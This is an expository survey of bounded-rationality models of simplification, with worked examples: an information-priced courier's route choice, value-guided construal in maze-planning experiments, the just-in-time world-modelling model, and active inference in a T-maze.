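The weights within a group can also mislead. For example, a courier who has always chosen his route by the weather might simplify by choosing the route with the lowest past average. He has crossed the bridge only on dry days, so his recorded average for it is 13 minutes. When he starts crossing it every day, he averages 22 minutes, which is slower than if he had never used it. His records were accurate for his old policy, but the new policy changed the mix of days on which he crosses.

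### Putting a price on information

So far the courier has either modelled the weather or ignored it, but one framework treats attention as a matter of degree. It penalizes the agent according to how much its actions depend on the state. Ortega and Braun developed this framework, and *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) uses it to explain how coarse models arise. Genewein and Braun (2013) had already argued that a limit on processing capacity produces abstractions.

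The charge is proportional to mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state *W* reduces uncertainty about the action *A*:

$$I(W;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid W),\qquad H(A)=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

If the courier always chooses his route by the weather, he takes each route on half of all days. Someone who does not know the weather is then uncertain by one bit about which route he will take, and someone who knows it has no uncertainty, so his policy uses one bit. If he always takes the ring road, his policy uses zero bits.

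Let *U*(*w*, *a*) be the utility of action *a* in state *w*, here minus the expected minutes, and let λ be the price in minutes per bit. The agent should choose the probabilities *p*(*a* | *w*) that maximize

$$\sum_{w,a}p(w)\,p(a\mid w)\,U(w,a)\;-\;\lambda\, I(W;A)$$

The total is 16.5 + λ minutes if the courier always follows the weather and 20 minutes if the courier ignores it. If these were the only two options, the courier should use the weather whenever λ is below 3.5 minutes per bit.

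### The exponential rule

He can do better with a policy in between. To find it, suppose that he starts with a habit *p*₀(*a*), a probability for each route before he looks at the sky, and pays λ for each bit by which he departs from it. In each state *w*, he maximizes

$$\sum_a p(a\mid w)\,U(w,a)-\lambda\sum_a p(a\mid w)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid w)}{p_0(a)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Let μ be the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to *p*(*a* | *w*) to zero gives

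$$U(w,a)-\lambda\log_2\frac{p(a\mid w)}{p_0(a)}-\frac{\lambda}{\ln 2}-\mu=0$$

The last two terms are the same for every action, so they only affect the normalizing constant *Z*(*w*):

$$p(a\mid w)=\frac{p_0(a)\,2^{\,U(w,a)/\lambda}}{Z(w)}$$

The average charge is smallest when the habit matches how often he takes each action over all days, *p*₀(*a*) = Σ *p*(*w*) *p*(*a* | *w*). It then equals λ times the mutual information. The two equations depend on each other, and a computer can solve them by starting from a guess and alternating between them.

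Under this rule, if each bit counts as 3.5 minutes, every 3.5 minutes that one route saves over the other doubles its odds relative to habit. On a dry day the bridge saves 7 minutes, so its odds are four times its habitual odds.

For the courier, the best policies at different prices are as follows. "Total" includes the charge for information.

| Price (minutes per bit) | Takes bridge on dry days | Takes bridge on wet days | Bits used | Mean trip | Total |
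|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 0.05% | 0.96 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| 3.5 | 72.5% | 6.9% | 0.36 | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 20.4% | 6.9% | 0.03 | 19.7 | 19.96 |
| 13.6 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

At 3.5 minutes per bit, always following the weather and always ignoring it both total 20 minutes, and the mixed policy takes almost a minute less. It does better because the first 0.36 bits shorten the average trip by about 2.2 minutes, while the remaining 0.64 would shorten it by only another 1.3.

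When the penalty λ exceeds about 13.57, the courier should ignore the weather completely. If his habit contains only a tiny share of bridge trips, the rule multiplies that share by 2^(7/λ) on dry days and 2^(−11/λ) on wet days. The share can persist only if these factors average more than one, and they average exactly one at λ ≈ 13.57. Above that value, the penalty leads him to merge dry and wet days without being told to.

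The exponential form is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, and the quantity the courier optimizes resembles free energy in physics. In *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) distinguish this kind of free energy from that of active inference, which measures how far beliefs and policies deviate from a reference model.

### Is mutual information the right cost?

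The courier drives to the bridge on 6.9% of wet days. These apparent mistakes make sense only if avoiding them would take effort, and even then only for some kinds of effort. If looking out of the window takes a fixed two minutes, he gains nothing by looking and then half ignoring what he sees. He should look and follow the weather if a look takes less than 3.5 minutes, and not bother otherwise. The range between 3.5 and 13.6 exists only if he can gather information in small amounts.

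Genewein and colleagues describe a procedure in which the amount of computation does behave roughly like this. The agent draws an action from its habit, predicts the result, and accepts the action with a probability that falls exponentially as the result gets worse relative to a target. Otherwise it draws another. The target is much like Simon's aspiration level. If the target is the best achievable time and one bit counts as much as 3.5 minutes of travel, the courier would accept the ring road one time in four on a dry day, because it is 7 minutes slower than the bridge. He would consider, on average, about 1.8 routes on a dry day and 1.5 on a wet one. The number of draws grows at least exponentially with the number of bits by which the final choice departs from habit, so information measures the work, though not in direct proportion.

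There are other ways to measure the resources a decision uses. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* builds up decisions from small transfers of probability between options and requires only that each transfer increase the measured resource use. The information measure used here is one special case. The choice of formula affects the courier's figure of 13.57, but not the general conclusion that the first distinctions to drop are those that use many resources and add little utility.

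### How categories and hierarchies arise

With more states and actions, the same rule produces systems of categories. Genewein and colleagues consider a program that sees which of 13 products a customer has bought and recommends another. Recommending a well-chosen specific product is worth 3 units of utility. Recommending the best-seller of the right category, such as fruit or computers, is worth 2.2, and recommending the best-seller of the right broad category, food or electronics, is worth 1.6.

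When the penalty for using information is very high, the program gives everyone the same recommendation. As the penalty falls, it moves through intermediate levels of detail to a specific recommendation for each purchase. These changes are abrupt: the program keeps the same set of recommendations over a range of penalties, only applying them more consistently, and then switches to a finer set. Genewein and colleagues stress that the groups come from the utilities, not from any similarity between the products that could be measured without knowing the utilities.

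The categories can also form in perception. In another simulation by Genewein and colleagues, an animal meets others of nine sizes, three small, three medium and three large. It should hunt the small and medium ones and flee from the large ones, and each size of small prey has its own best method of attack. The researchers compared a sensor that reports size with some random error against one optimized together with the choice of action, each with a capacity of about two bits. The optimized sensor told the small sizes apart precisely but did not distinguish among the medium sizes or among the large ones, because finer distinctions there would not improve the animal's actions. The animal with the optimized sensor did better than the one with the ordinary sensor.

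Genewein and colleagues then increased the penalty for adjusting the animal's actions to what it perceived. Using separate methods for different prey was no longer worthwhile, and the optimized sensor distinguished only predators from prey. The animal did as well as one with the ordinary sensor but used less perceptual capacity. How finely an agent should perceive the world therefore depends partly on how many different responses it can manage.

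A third simulation produced a division of labor. An automated system examines patients with one of six types of disease, two of the heart and four of the lungs, and refers each patient to one of three specialists, who can do a few more tests. When all six types are equally common, the best system has one specialist for heart disease and two for lung disease, each handling a different category. When heart disease becomes more common, it is better to have a specialist for each type of heart disease and only one for lung disease. The best categories therefore depend on how common each type of case is as well as on the stakes.

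A hierarchy can also make decisions that require more processing than any single component can do. Picking the right treatment for each of the six types takes about 2.6 bits. Two stages can manage this even if neither can process more than 1.58 bits, the amount needed to choose among three options. But in this model, splitting the work helps only if the referral stage is the less resource-intensive of the two and has too few categories to do the whole job. Otherwise, it is best to do all the processing in one stage.

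These are small, hand-built examples. For a single decision such as the courier's, the alternating calculation provably reaches the best solution. Genewein and colleagues had no such proof for the two-stage systems, so they could not rule out better solutions. In a later paper, *A Generalized Information-Theoretic Framework for the Emergence of Hierarchical Abstractions* (2022), Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras search for tree-shaped models that are fine in some places and coarse in others, and they allow for information that the agent should leave out because it is irrelevant or confidential.

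### Does finding a simplification cost more than it saves?

The figure of 3.5 minutes came from a calculation with the detailed model. Someone who can do that calculation already knows the best route for each kind of day and has no use for a coarse model. In general, choosing the best simplification is itself a decision problem, often harder than the original one. If the agent simplifies that problem too, it has to choose a simplification for it, and so on without end.

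Researchers largely accept that finding a good abstraction can require solving the full problem first. Abel and colleagues write that exact abstractions "often require solving for optimal behavior, thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction", and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the point. Their experiments solved each problem completely before merging any states, to find out how much compression is possible, so the results are not evidence that an agent would save effort overall. The method of Genewein and colleagues has the same weakness, since its simple form evaluates every action in every state at each round, which is easy with 13 products but infeasible in chess.

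An agent can look for a good simplification instead of the best one. Dearden and Boutilier studied simplifications that a planner can generate quickly by dropping variables that have little effect on the rewards. The lost value has a known bound, and the planner can restore the variables later if it has time. Baum and colleagues thought that dropping variables everywhere at once, in a fixed order, was too inflexible, and that people who describe a problem usually mention only variables that matter somewhere. Their robot instead adds detail near its current position and removes it elsewhere as it moves.

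This makes the search less demanding but does not settle when to stop refining. At some point the agent has to follow a rule that it does not evaluate, much as Bratman's planners rely on habits that govern when they reconsider. Following such a rule ends the regress, but it leaves the agent with no assurance that it stopped at a sensible level of detail in the particular case.

Another answer is that a simplification, if reused, can save more time than it took to find. Suppose the courier spends an hour going through old records and discovers that the weather is what matters. If looking at the sky takes no time, he saves 3.5 minutes a trip and has recovered the hour by the eighteenth. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures this kind of gain by comparing how long an agent takes to solve a new problem from scratch with how long it takes using information from an earlier one.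 *The Value of Abstraction* adds that abstractions help an agent generalize and decide what to explore while it is learning. But reuse requires a reasonably stable world. If the city changed the bridge's schedule after ten trips, the courier would have recovered only 35 minutes of his hour.

Finding a simplification takes work, but the agent may not have to use its own resources to do it. A designer can choose the states of a robot's world model, and evolution may have shaped an animal's senses over many generations.

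The objection has less force if the theory only describes what a well-adapted agent does. Gottwald and Braun separate "process" interpretations, on which the agent itself carries out the optimization, from "as if" interpretations, on which the mathematics only describes its behavior. On an "as if" interpretation, the information-theoretic rule gives a benchmark for comparing agents, which is the highest expected utility achievable with a given capacity in bits. A courier whose policy uses 0.36 bits can't average less than about 17.8 minutes, however he arrived at that policy. But this interpretation doesn't explain how any agent gets near the benchmark.

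The objection therefore rules out the idea that an agent computes its ideal simplification afresh for every decision, but not the use of coarse models that are easy to find, reusable, or supplied by someone else. The hardest case is a coarse model that an agent builds for one new problem and then discards, because a single use has to justify all the effort of finding it. Psychologists call such a model a construal, and people appear to form them within seconds.

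## How people simplify a maze before planning a route

Someone crossing an unfamiliar maze must form a construal, or simplified representation, of it on the spot. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people plan with only part of the maze in mind, and whether that part is the most useful one for the effort of representing it. Most earlier research on planning assumed that people represent the whole problem and save effort by considering fewer sequences of actions, like a chess player who looks only a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues proposed that people also simplify the problem itself, a theory they called value-guided construal.

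### Choosing a construal and planning in it

The theory consists of two nested loops. The outer loop picks a construal, and the inner loop finds the best plan according to that construal.

A construal is a set of cause-effect relationships. In a living room, one such relationship is that walking into the couch stops you, and another is that pulling on the coffee table moves it. Someone who includes the table but leaves out the couch may plan to pull the table backward and then stumble over the couch. Each relationship *i* gives a probability *f*ᵢ for the next state *s′* when the planner takes action *a* in state *s*. The construal *c* multiplies the probabilities from the relationships it includes, and *Z* rescales the products so that they add up to one:

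$$P_c(s,a\to s')=\frac{1}{Z(s,a)}\prod_{i\in c} f_i(s,a\to s')$$

The states, actions and utilities stay the same as in the full task, so a construal of this kind omits causes but does not merge states. But a planner who omits an obstacle will wrongly predict that she can walk through it, which makes her model an idealization. This does no harm as long as her plan never takes her where the obstacle is.

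The value of a construal is the utility of the resulting plan minus the complexity of the representation:

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-C(c),\qquad C(c)=|c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". The plan π_c is the best one according to the construal, but *U* measures how well it works in the real task. The complexity |*c*| is the number of cause-effect relationships in the construal. This formula penalizes the planner for how much she keeps in her model, whereas Genewein and colleagues penalized an agent for how closely its actions depend on the state.

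### A worked example

In the invented maze below, S is the start, G is the goal, and A, B and C are obstacles that each cover two squares. The planner can move up, down, left or right. As in Ho and colleagues' calculations, each step and each obstacle in the construal adds a penalty of 1.

```
C C . B .
. . . B .
S . A . G
. . A . .
. . . . .
```

Three obstacles allow eight construals. If the planner includes none of them, she plans to walk straight across and runs into A. The formula assumes that she then keeps following her plan, pushing against A forever. Ho and colleagues discounted each later step by a factor of 0.99, which limits the cost of getting stuck to about 100. Rounded to whole numbers, four of the construals compare as follows:

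| Obstacles included | Planned route | Result in the real maze | Utility | Complexity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight across, 4 steps | Stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Over the top of A, 6 steps | Stuck at B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Along the bottom row, 8 steps | Reaches the goal | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| A, B and C | Along the bottom row, 8 steps | Reaches the goal | −8 | 3 | −11 |

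The other four construals leave out A or B, and a plan based on any of them would get her stuck. The best construal contains A and B. She never has to walk around B, but she would choose the wrong route if she left it out. C is not worth including because it makes no difference to her plan.

Ho and colleagues assumed that people sometimes pick a construal other than the best one. They made the probability of each construal proportional to exp(VOR(*c*)/α), with α = 0.1. Adding C lowers the value by 1, which makes the construal about 22,000 times less likely (*e*¹⁰). The predicted awareness of an obstacle is the total probability of the construals that contain it, so here it is almost 1 for A and B and almost 0 for C.

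The real mazes had seven obstacles and therefore 128 construals. A computer planned a route for each construal and tested it in the full maze. Ho and colleagues used this procedure to work out what an ideal simplifier would represent, and then checked whether people represent the same things. They wrote that readers should not take the procedure as a description of what happens in a person's head.

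### The maze experiments

Participants recruited online used arrow keys to move a blue dot to a goal on an 11 × 11 grid. Every maze had the same black, plus-shaped walls at its center, but the start, the goal and the blue obstacles changed each time. Ho and colleagues preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions and their rules for excluding data in advance. After exclusions, they had data from 825 people in the planning experiments.

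In the first experiment, 161 people each crossed 12 mazes containing 84 obstacles in total. After each maze, they saw its obstacles highlighted one at a time and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale. Obstacles with a predicted probability above one half were much more likely than the rest to get an average rating in the upper half of the scale (χ² = 23.03, *p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶).

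These ratings might have reflected what people came across on the way rather than what they had used to plan. So in the next experiment, the obstacles became invisible after the first step but still blocked movement, and people had to plan the whole route in advance. On half of the trials, the researchers stopped participants after two steps and asked for the ratings right away. The theory still predicted the ratings.

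A third experiment used four "critical" mazes with obstacles that affect the choice of route but lie far from the best route. Half of the participants rated their awareness of the obstacles. The others took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze and how confident they were.

In the last two experiments, the obstacles were invisible until the participant moved the mouse over them, and only one was visible at a time. This let the researchers record which obstacles people looked at while planning, and for how long.

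Ho and colleagues also developed a more flexible version of the theory, in which the planner can revise her construal as the plan proceeds and pays only for obstacles she adds. The last column shows how much of the variation between obstacles this version explained:

| Experiment | People | Measure | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles always visible | 161 | Awareness | 0.53 |
| Obstacles hidden after first step | 162 | Awareness | 0.44 |
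| Critical mazes | 78 | Correct recall | 0.87 |
| | | Confidence in recall | 0.81 |
| Critical mazes | 78 | Awareness | 0.74 |
| Mouse, first set of mazes | 167 | Whether people looked | 0.42 |
| | | How long they looked | 0.30 |
| Mouse, critical mazes | 179 | Whether people looked | 0.61 |
| | | How long they looked | 0.48 |

These figures make the theory look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the researchers fitted its parameters separately to each measure. They also describe the average response to each obstacle, which hides differences between people. The fits are closest for the critical mazes, probably because Ho and colleagues designed those mazes to separate relevant obstacles from irrelevant ones.

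### Ruling out other explanations

Ho and colleagues ran two kinds of control experiment to check whether people remember some obstacles better just because they stand out, or because the dot passed near them. In one, new participants looked at the same patterns for as long as earlier participants had spent planning, but their only task was to press a key when a red dot appeared. In the other, new participants followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them.

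The theory still helped explain the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers. Its coefficient for correct recall fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58. Its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, so seeing the maze or moving through it may account for much of the pattern in how sure people felt.

People might instead hold the whole maze in mind and become aware of certain obstacles only because their search for a route keeps running into them. Ho and colleagues simulated two such search algorithms and counted how often each ran into each obstacle. Both searches begin at the start square, so they tend to predict awareness of obstacles near the start and in dead ends that look promising. Value-guided construal also predicts awareness of distant obstacles if they would change the plan.

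The researchers compared the theory with ten rival predictors. Besides the two searches, they tested two predictors based on the successor representation, a summary of which squares a person can expect to visit later. The other six measured how close an obstacle was, in space or time, to landmarks such as the goal or to the path taken. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time. On each of the nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most.

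So whether an obstacle mattered to the plan strongly affected whether participants represented it. But some rival models also predicted the responses well, and one did better than value-guided construal on some measures.

### Attention spills over to nearby obstacles

The theory leaves out how visual attention works. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings from the first two maze experiments and ran a new one in person with 35 people. Participants had six seconds to study each maze while keeping their eyes on its center, which the researchers checked with an eye tracker. The obstacles then disappeared, and participants had to find their way to the goal.

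In all three datasets, people who were more aware of an obstacle's closest neighbors were also more aware of the obstacle itself, while those who were more aware of the farthest obstacles were less aware of it. Value-guided construal predicts no such effect, because it scores an obstacle only by its influence on the plan. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for the theory's predictions.

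People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right, but there was no consistent effect for top and bottom. Twelve of the new mazes had their relevant obstacles mainly on one side, and in three of those mazes, people on average paid more attention to the wrong side. Some participants tended to concentrate on one side whether or not the relevant obstacles were mostly there.

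da Silva Castanheira and colleagues adjusted the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted probability with those of other obstacles within three squares. In the small maze above, C would no longer be close to zero, because B is nearby. The adjusted version fitted the ratings better in all three data sets. In the new experiment, however, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides.

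In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the study relied on people's reports of their own awareness and gave no evidence that noticing an irrelevant obstacle makes anyone plan worse. The researchers replied that awareness ratings in the earlier experiments closely matched the memory test results, with a correlation of 0.86 across obstacles. They also added an analysis of performance, which surprisingly showed that people finished a maze faster when their awareness departed further from the ideal construal.

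The researchers suggested that one-sided mazes may explain this, since people solve them faster and the theory ignores one-sidedness. Participants also solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds with few wasted moves, so a better construal could not have helped much. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about which obstacles people notice than about whether noticing the right ones improves performance.

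Another reviewer found it psychologically implausible that people would first form the ideal construal and then blur it, which is the order of calculation in the adjusted model. The researchers agreed that this was an important point and suggested that attention may instead narrow the possible construals early, but they left a model of this to later work. All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper.

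### Building the construal during the simulation

In *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) applied the regress objection to value-guided construal. They argued that testing many construals against the full maze takes more work than planning with every obstacle from the start.

In their alternative, the planner simulates a single route, without first searching over construals, and adds an obstacle only when the simulation is about to run into it. In the small maze, she begins with only the start and the goal in mind and imagines walking straight across. Before each imagined step, she checks the next square against the maze in front of her. After one step she finds A in the way, adds it to her construal and plans again from there. The new plan goes over the top of A, where she finds B and adds it too. Her third plan takes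 her down to the bottom row and on to the goal. She has found the ideal construal without comparing any construals or considering C.

The route search in this model is slightly random, so after meeting A the planner will sometimes go down at once. Her construal then contains only A, but she still reaches the goal. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a construal that leaves out B scores very badly, because someone who plans without B may push against it forever. A planner who can look again and change her route does not need to guard against that. The model also includes forgetting, so an obstacle that has not mattered for some time may drop out of the construal.

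Chen and colleagues tested the efficiency of the just-in-time procedure on 40 random mazes with five to ten obstacles each. They penalized each method for the length of its route, the number of obstacles it represented and the number of positions it examined. The just-in-time procedure did best under most combinations of penalties. The ideal construal did best only when there was no penalty for computation and a low penalty for representing obstacles. When the penalty was high for computation and low for representation, including every obstacle worked best. On average, the just-in-time procedure represented fewer obstacles than the ideal construal contained.

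The new model also fit the human data better when Chen and colleagues refitted both theories to all nine measures from the maze experiments. Its predictions had the higher correlation with people's responses on every measure. For correct recall, the difference was small (0.95 against 0.93) and the two theories' predictions correlated with each other at 0.95, so that measure hardly distinguishes them.

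The just-in-time model's advantage was larger in predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. The correlations were 0.88 against 0.65 for the first set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 for the critical ones. But this version of the task may favor the just-in-time model, because participants could not see the obstacles in advance and so could not choose the ideal construal before they started exploring.

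Chen and colleagues used a different task to distinguish between the two theories. Participants saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but it would have landed in the same bucket without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting one would change which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for obstacles that could change the result, whereas the just-in-time model predicts better memory for those that the imagined ball hits most often. The 50 participants had better memory for the obstacles that the ball was certain to hit. Across obstacles, their memory correlated at 0.84 with the predictions of the just-in-time model and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

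In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues tested whether people simply remembered what they had looked at. In one, a teleporter moved the ball from an entrance to an exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed which obstacles the ball would hit but left the picture almost the same. People remembered obstacles better in the version where the ball would hit them.

This is good evidence that people store what their simulation uses, even if it turns out to make no difference. However, the participants were predicting an event rather than choosing actions, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt the value formula to measure how closely a construal's predictions matched those of a simulation with every obstacle. Nobody has yet run an equally clear test in mazes, where the construal guides a choice of route.

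### Do people optimize?

The data from Ho and colleagues support the claim that the obstacles people represent resemble those an ideal simplifier would choose. This is weaker than their conclusion that people "optimally balance" the complexity of a representation against its usefulness. Many procedures could produce the same resemblance, including the just-in-time model, which involves no weighing of benefits against complexity. In that model, an obstacle enters the construal because it is in the way of the imagined route, and such obstacles usually happen to be worth representing.

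At present the evidence favors a cheap procedure of this kind. It requires far less computation than a search over construals, fits all nine maze measures at least slightly better, and correctly predicted the memory errors in the ball task. It also fits the findings on attention more naturally, since a person who is checking the squares along an imagined route could easily notice whatever lies beside it. (da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest combining the two accounts, but nobody has tested the combination.)

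The optimization theory remains a useful benchmark, because without it one could not say that a person has represented too much or too little. The trade-off may still explain why people use the just-in-time procedure, if they learned or evolved to use it because it usually gives good results for little effort. None of these experiments tests that possibility. A direct test would be to vary the effort needed to represent an obstacle, for example by giving people a second memory task, and see whether they drop the least useful obstacles first.

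### Choosing how finely to look

People planning a route through a maze decide which obstacles to represent, but not how precisely to represent them. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, let people choose the level of precision in a game about alchemy. Seventy participants tried to discover how flasks affected one another's temperature, color and weight. At each step they changed one property of one flask and chose whether to observe the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. They then had to use what they had learned to reach goals, such as bringing a flask to a certain weight.

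Coarse observations merged values that finer ones kept separate, but the finer observations were noisier, so the finest level was not necessarily the most informative about the rules. Participants chose medium detail on 43% of decisions, fine on 38% and coarse on 19%. Over the four tasks, medium choices rose from 35% to 46%, while coarse choices fell from 25% to 17%.

Dai and colleagues describe the increase in medium choices as a move from both extremes toward a level of detail just sufficient for the goals. However, the share of fine choices, calculated by subtraction, fell only from 40% to 37%. Most of the increase came from a drop in coarse choices, and on average people chose slightly more detail at the end than at the start. This is evidence against the idea that they were simply minimizing complexity, and it gives little support to the idea that they learned to discard unnecessary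 detail.

People who chose medium detail more often also reached more goals, but the correlation was weak (*r* = 0.24, *p* = 0.042). The researchers found no reliable evidence that individuals did better on tasks where they used medium detail more than usual. They treat the result as an association, not proof that medium detail helped.

The researchers' explanation is that people prefer representations that widen the range of goals they can plan for. A measure of this range predicted participants' choice of detail better than a measure of how much each observation would reduce uncertainty. But because fine observations were noisier, someone who cared only about accuracy might also have preferred the medium level. Some participants may also have picked it only because it was the middle of three options. Participants took about equally long to decide at each level, so there is no sign that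 finer detail was harder to process. The experiment shows that people adjust their level of detail to the task, but it does not show them trading usefulness against mental effort, as value-guided construal requires.

### From mazes to everyday plans

Ho and colleagues compare solving their mazes to finding a route through a museum on a map or getting a knight across a chessboard. In both cases everything relevant is visible, and the planner only has to decide what to take into account. The results probably carry over to such tasks fairly well, though an *eLife* reviewer pointed out that a maze seen from above looks very different from what someone sees while walking through a real place.

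People make many everyday plans away from the scene. Someone at home deciding how to cross the city can't glance at the next street to see whether it is blocked. The just-in-time procedure depends on such glances, so she would have to rely on memory instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that people planning a route through their hometown may start from landmarks that were useful on earlier trips and add others as they plan. That would combine a ready-made construal with one built during the simulation.

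The mazes are also unusual in that an obstacle affects only someone who tries to enter its squares, so a planner who checks the next step will find every obstacle on her route in time. A bus strike, by contrast, can ruin a journey without being anywhere along the route, and a planner who looked only one step ahead would not discover it until she reached the stop.

Finally, the experimenters had already divided each maze into seven obstacles, so participants only had to choose which of them to consider. Someone planning a holiday has no such list and has to think of the weather, her passport or a friend's wedding before she can decide whether to include it. Neither theory explains how she does that. Savage suspected that no sharp principle governs the choice of a small world, and these experiments don't address that part of his problem.

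## Agents in predictive processing and active inference

In predictive processing, the brain has a world model that runs all the time, unlike a construal, which lasts for one task. The brain corrects this model whenever signals from the eyes, skin and muscles differ from its predictions. In active inference, which extends the theory to action, the brain can also remove a mismatch by moving the body until the prediction comes true.

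The idea that perceivers match sensory input against an internal model goes back to the 19th-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. Gottwald and Braun recount that Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel implemented it in a neural network in 1995. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used the same mathematics in a theory of the cortex, which he then extended to action. He also proposed a "free energy principle" about self-organizing systems of every kind. *Learned uncertainty* treats predictive processing as an application of that principle that specifies how brains carry it out.

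### Reaching for a cup

A prediction error is the difference between the signal a brain predicts and the signal it receives. In predictive processing, the brain arranges its predictions in a hierarchy. Suppose a man reaches for a cup of tea. The top level predicts that he will be drinking in a few seconds. The level below predicts that his hand will go out, then his fingers will close, then the cup will rise. The lowest level predicts, many times a second, how stretched each muscle will feel and where the image of his hand will fall on the retina.

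Each level of the brain's predictive hierarchy sends predictions down and receives errors from below. Before a person reaches out, the lowest level predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm while the arm is still in their lap. The brain could remove the resulting error by accepting that the arm is in the lap. To start the movement, it instead gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is still, and reflexes contract the muscles until the feeling matches the prediction.

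If someone nudges the cup an inch to the left, the lower levels adjust the reach and the top level stays the same. If the cup is empty, adjusting the fingers won't remove the error, so the error travels up the hierarchy until the top level stops predicting a drink.

"Drinking tea" is a coarse state because it covers countless combinations of joint angles and lasts for several seconds. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) also describes models in which higher-level states change less often than lower-level ones and provide the context for them. This hierarchy resembles Bratman's partial plans, in which an agent settles the end first and the details later. But the modeller usually decides how many levels there are and what states each contains, so the hierarchy does not explain where the coarse states come from.

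### Variational free energy

Active inference uses two formulas, one for beliefs about the present and one for plans. A small maze illustrates both. A rat stands at the junction of a T-maze, which has a left arm, a right arm and a stem. The good arm gives cheese with probability 0.8 and a shock otherwise, and the bad arm has the opposite probabilities. The rat doesn't know which arm is good, but a cue at the foot of the stem points to the good arm 95% of the time, as in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020). The rat has two moves and can't leave an arm once it enters.

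Its world model assigns a joint probability *p*(*o*, *s*) to each observation *o* and hidden state *s*, where *s* is the identity of the good arm. Suppose the rat visits the cue, which points left. Let *q*(*s*) be its belief about the hidden state. The variational free energy of that belief, in bits, is

$$F=\sum_s q(s)\log_2\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}=D\bigl(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\bigr)-\log_2 p(o)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The last term is the surprise, which is larger for less probable observations. The cue points left half the time, so the surprise is one bit whatever the rat believes. *F* can't be lower than the surprise, and equals it when *q* is the belief given by Bayes' rule.

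The same quantity also equals complexity plus inaccuracy. Complexity measures how far the rat has moved from its earlier belief of 50%, and inaccuracy measures how badly the new belief predicts the cue:

| Belief that the left arm is good | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.198 | 2.198 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 0.286 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.074 | 1.074 |

The rat could apply Bayes' rule directly with two hidden states, but with millions it would have to add up the probability of the observation over all of them. Minimizing *F* avoids this sum, because the rat can compare beliefs without knowing the surprise. It can also consider only beliefs of a simple form and settle for the best of those.

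The complexity term favours coarse models to some extent, since a change in the rat's beliefs has to improve its predictions enough to justify the change. But a distinction is still judged by whether it helps to predict observations. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues' simulated animal ignored differences in size that did not affect its best action, no matter how well it could have predicted them.

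### Expected free energy and the T-maze

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that the rat has already made. To plan, it has to consider observations that it has not made yet. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) describes expected free energy as the free energy an agent expects after following a course of action. (Writers on active inference often call a fixed sequence of actions a policy. By the definitions used so far, it is a plan.) For a single action *u*, a common version is

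$$G(u)=\underbrace{D\bigl(Q(o\mid u)\,\|\,\tilde P(o)\bigr)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s Q(s\mid u)\,H\bigl[P(o\mid s)\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

*Q*(*o* | *u*) gives the probabilities of what the rat will observe if it takes the action. The preferences *P̃*(*o*) are also a probability distribution, in which more desirable observations have higher probability. Risk measures how much the two distributions differ. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the rat knew the hidden state. Some versions add a "novelty" term for what the agent would learn about how its environment works.

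Suppose the preferences are 0.64 for cheese, 0.16 for each of the cue's two signals and 0.04 for a shock. Cheese is then four times as probable as a signal, and a signal four times as probable as a shock, so each step is worth two bits. The rat looks one move ahead:

| Move | Predicted observations | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First move, either arm | Cheese 50%, shock 50% | 1.644 | 0.722 | 2.366 |
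| First move, cue | Left 50%, right 50% | 1.644 | 0.286 | 1.930 |
| After the cue points left, left arm | Cheese 77%, shock 23% | 0.786 | 0.722 | 1.508 |
| After the cue points left, right arm | Cheese 23%, shock 77% | 2.946 | 0.722 | 3.668 |

The rat goes to the cue and then to the left arm. On the first move, the arms and the cue are equally desirable on average, so the rat chooses the option that provides the most information. The cue provides 0.714 bits about which arm is good, while an arm provides only 0.278 because even the good one sometimes gives a shock.

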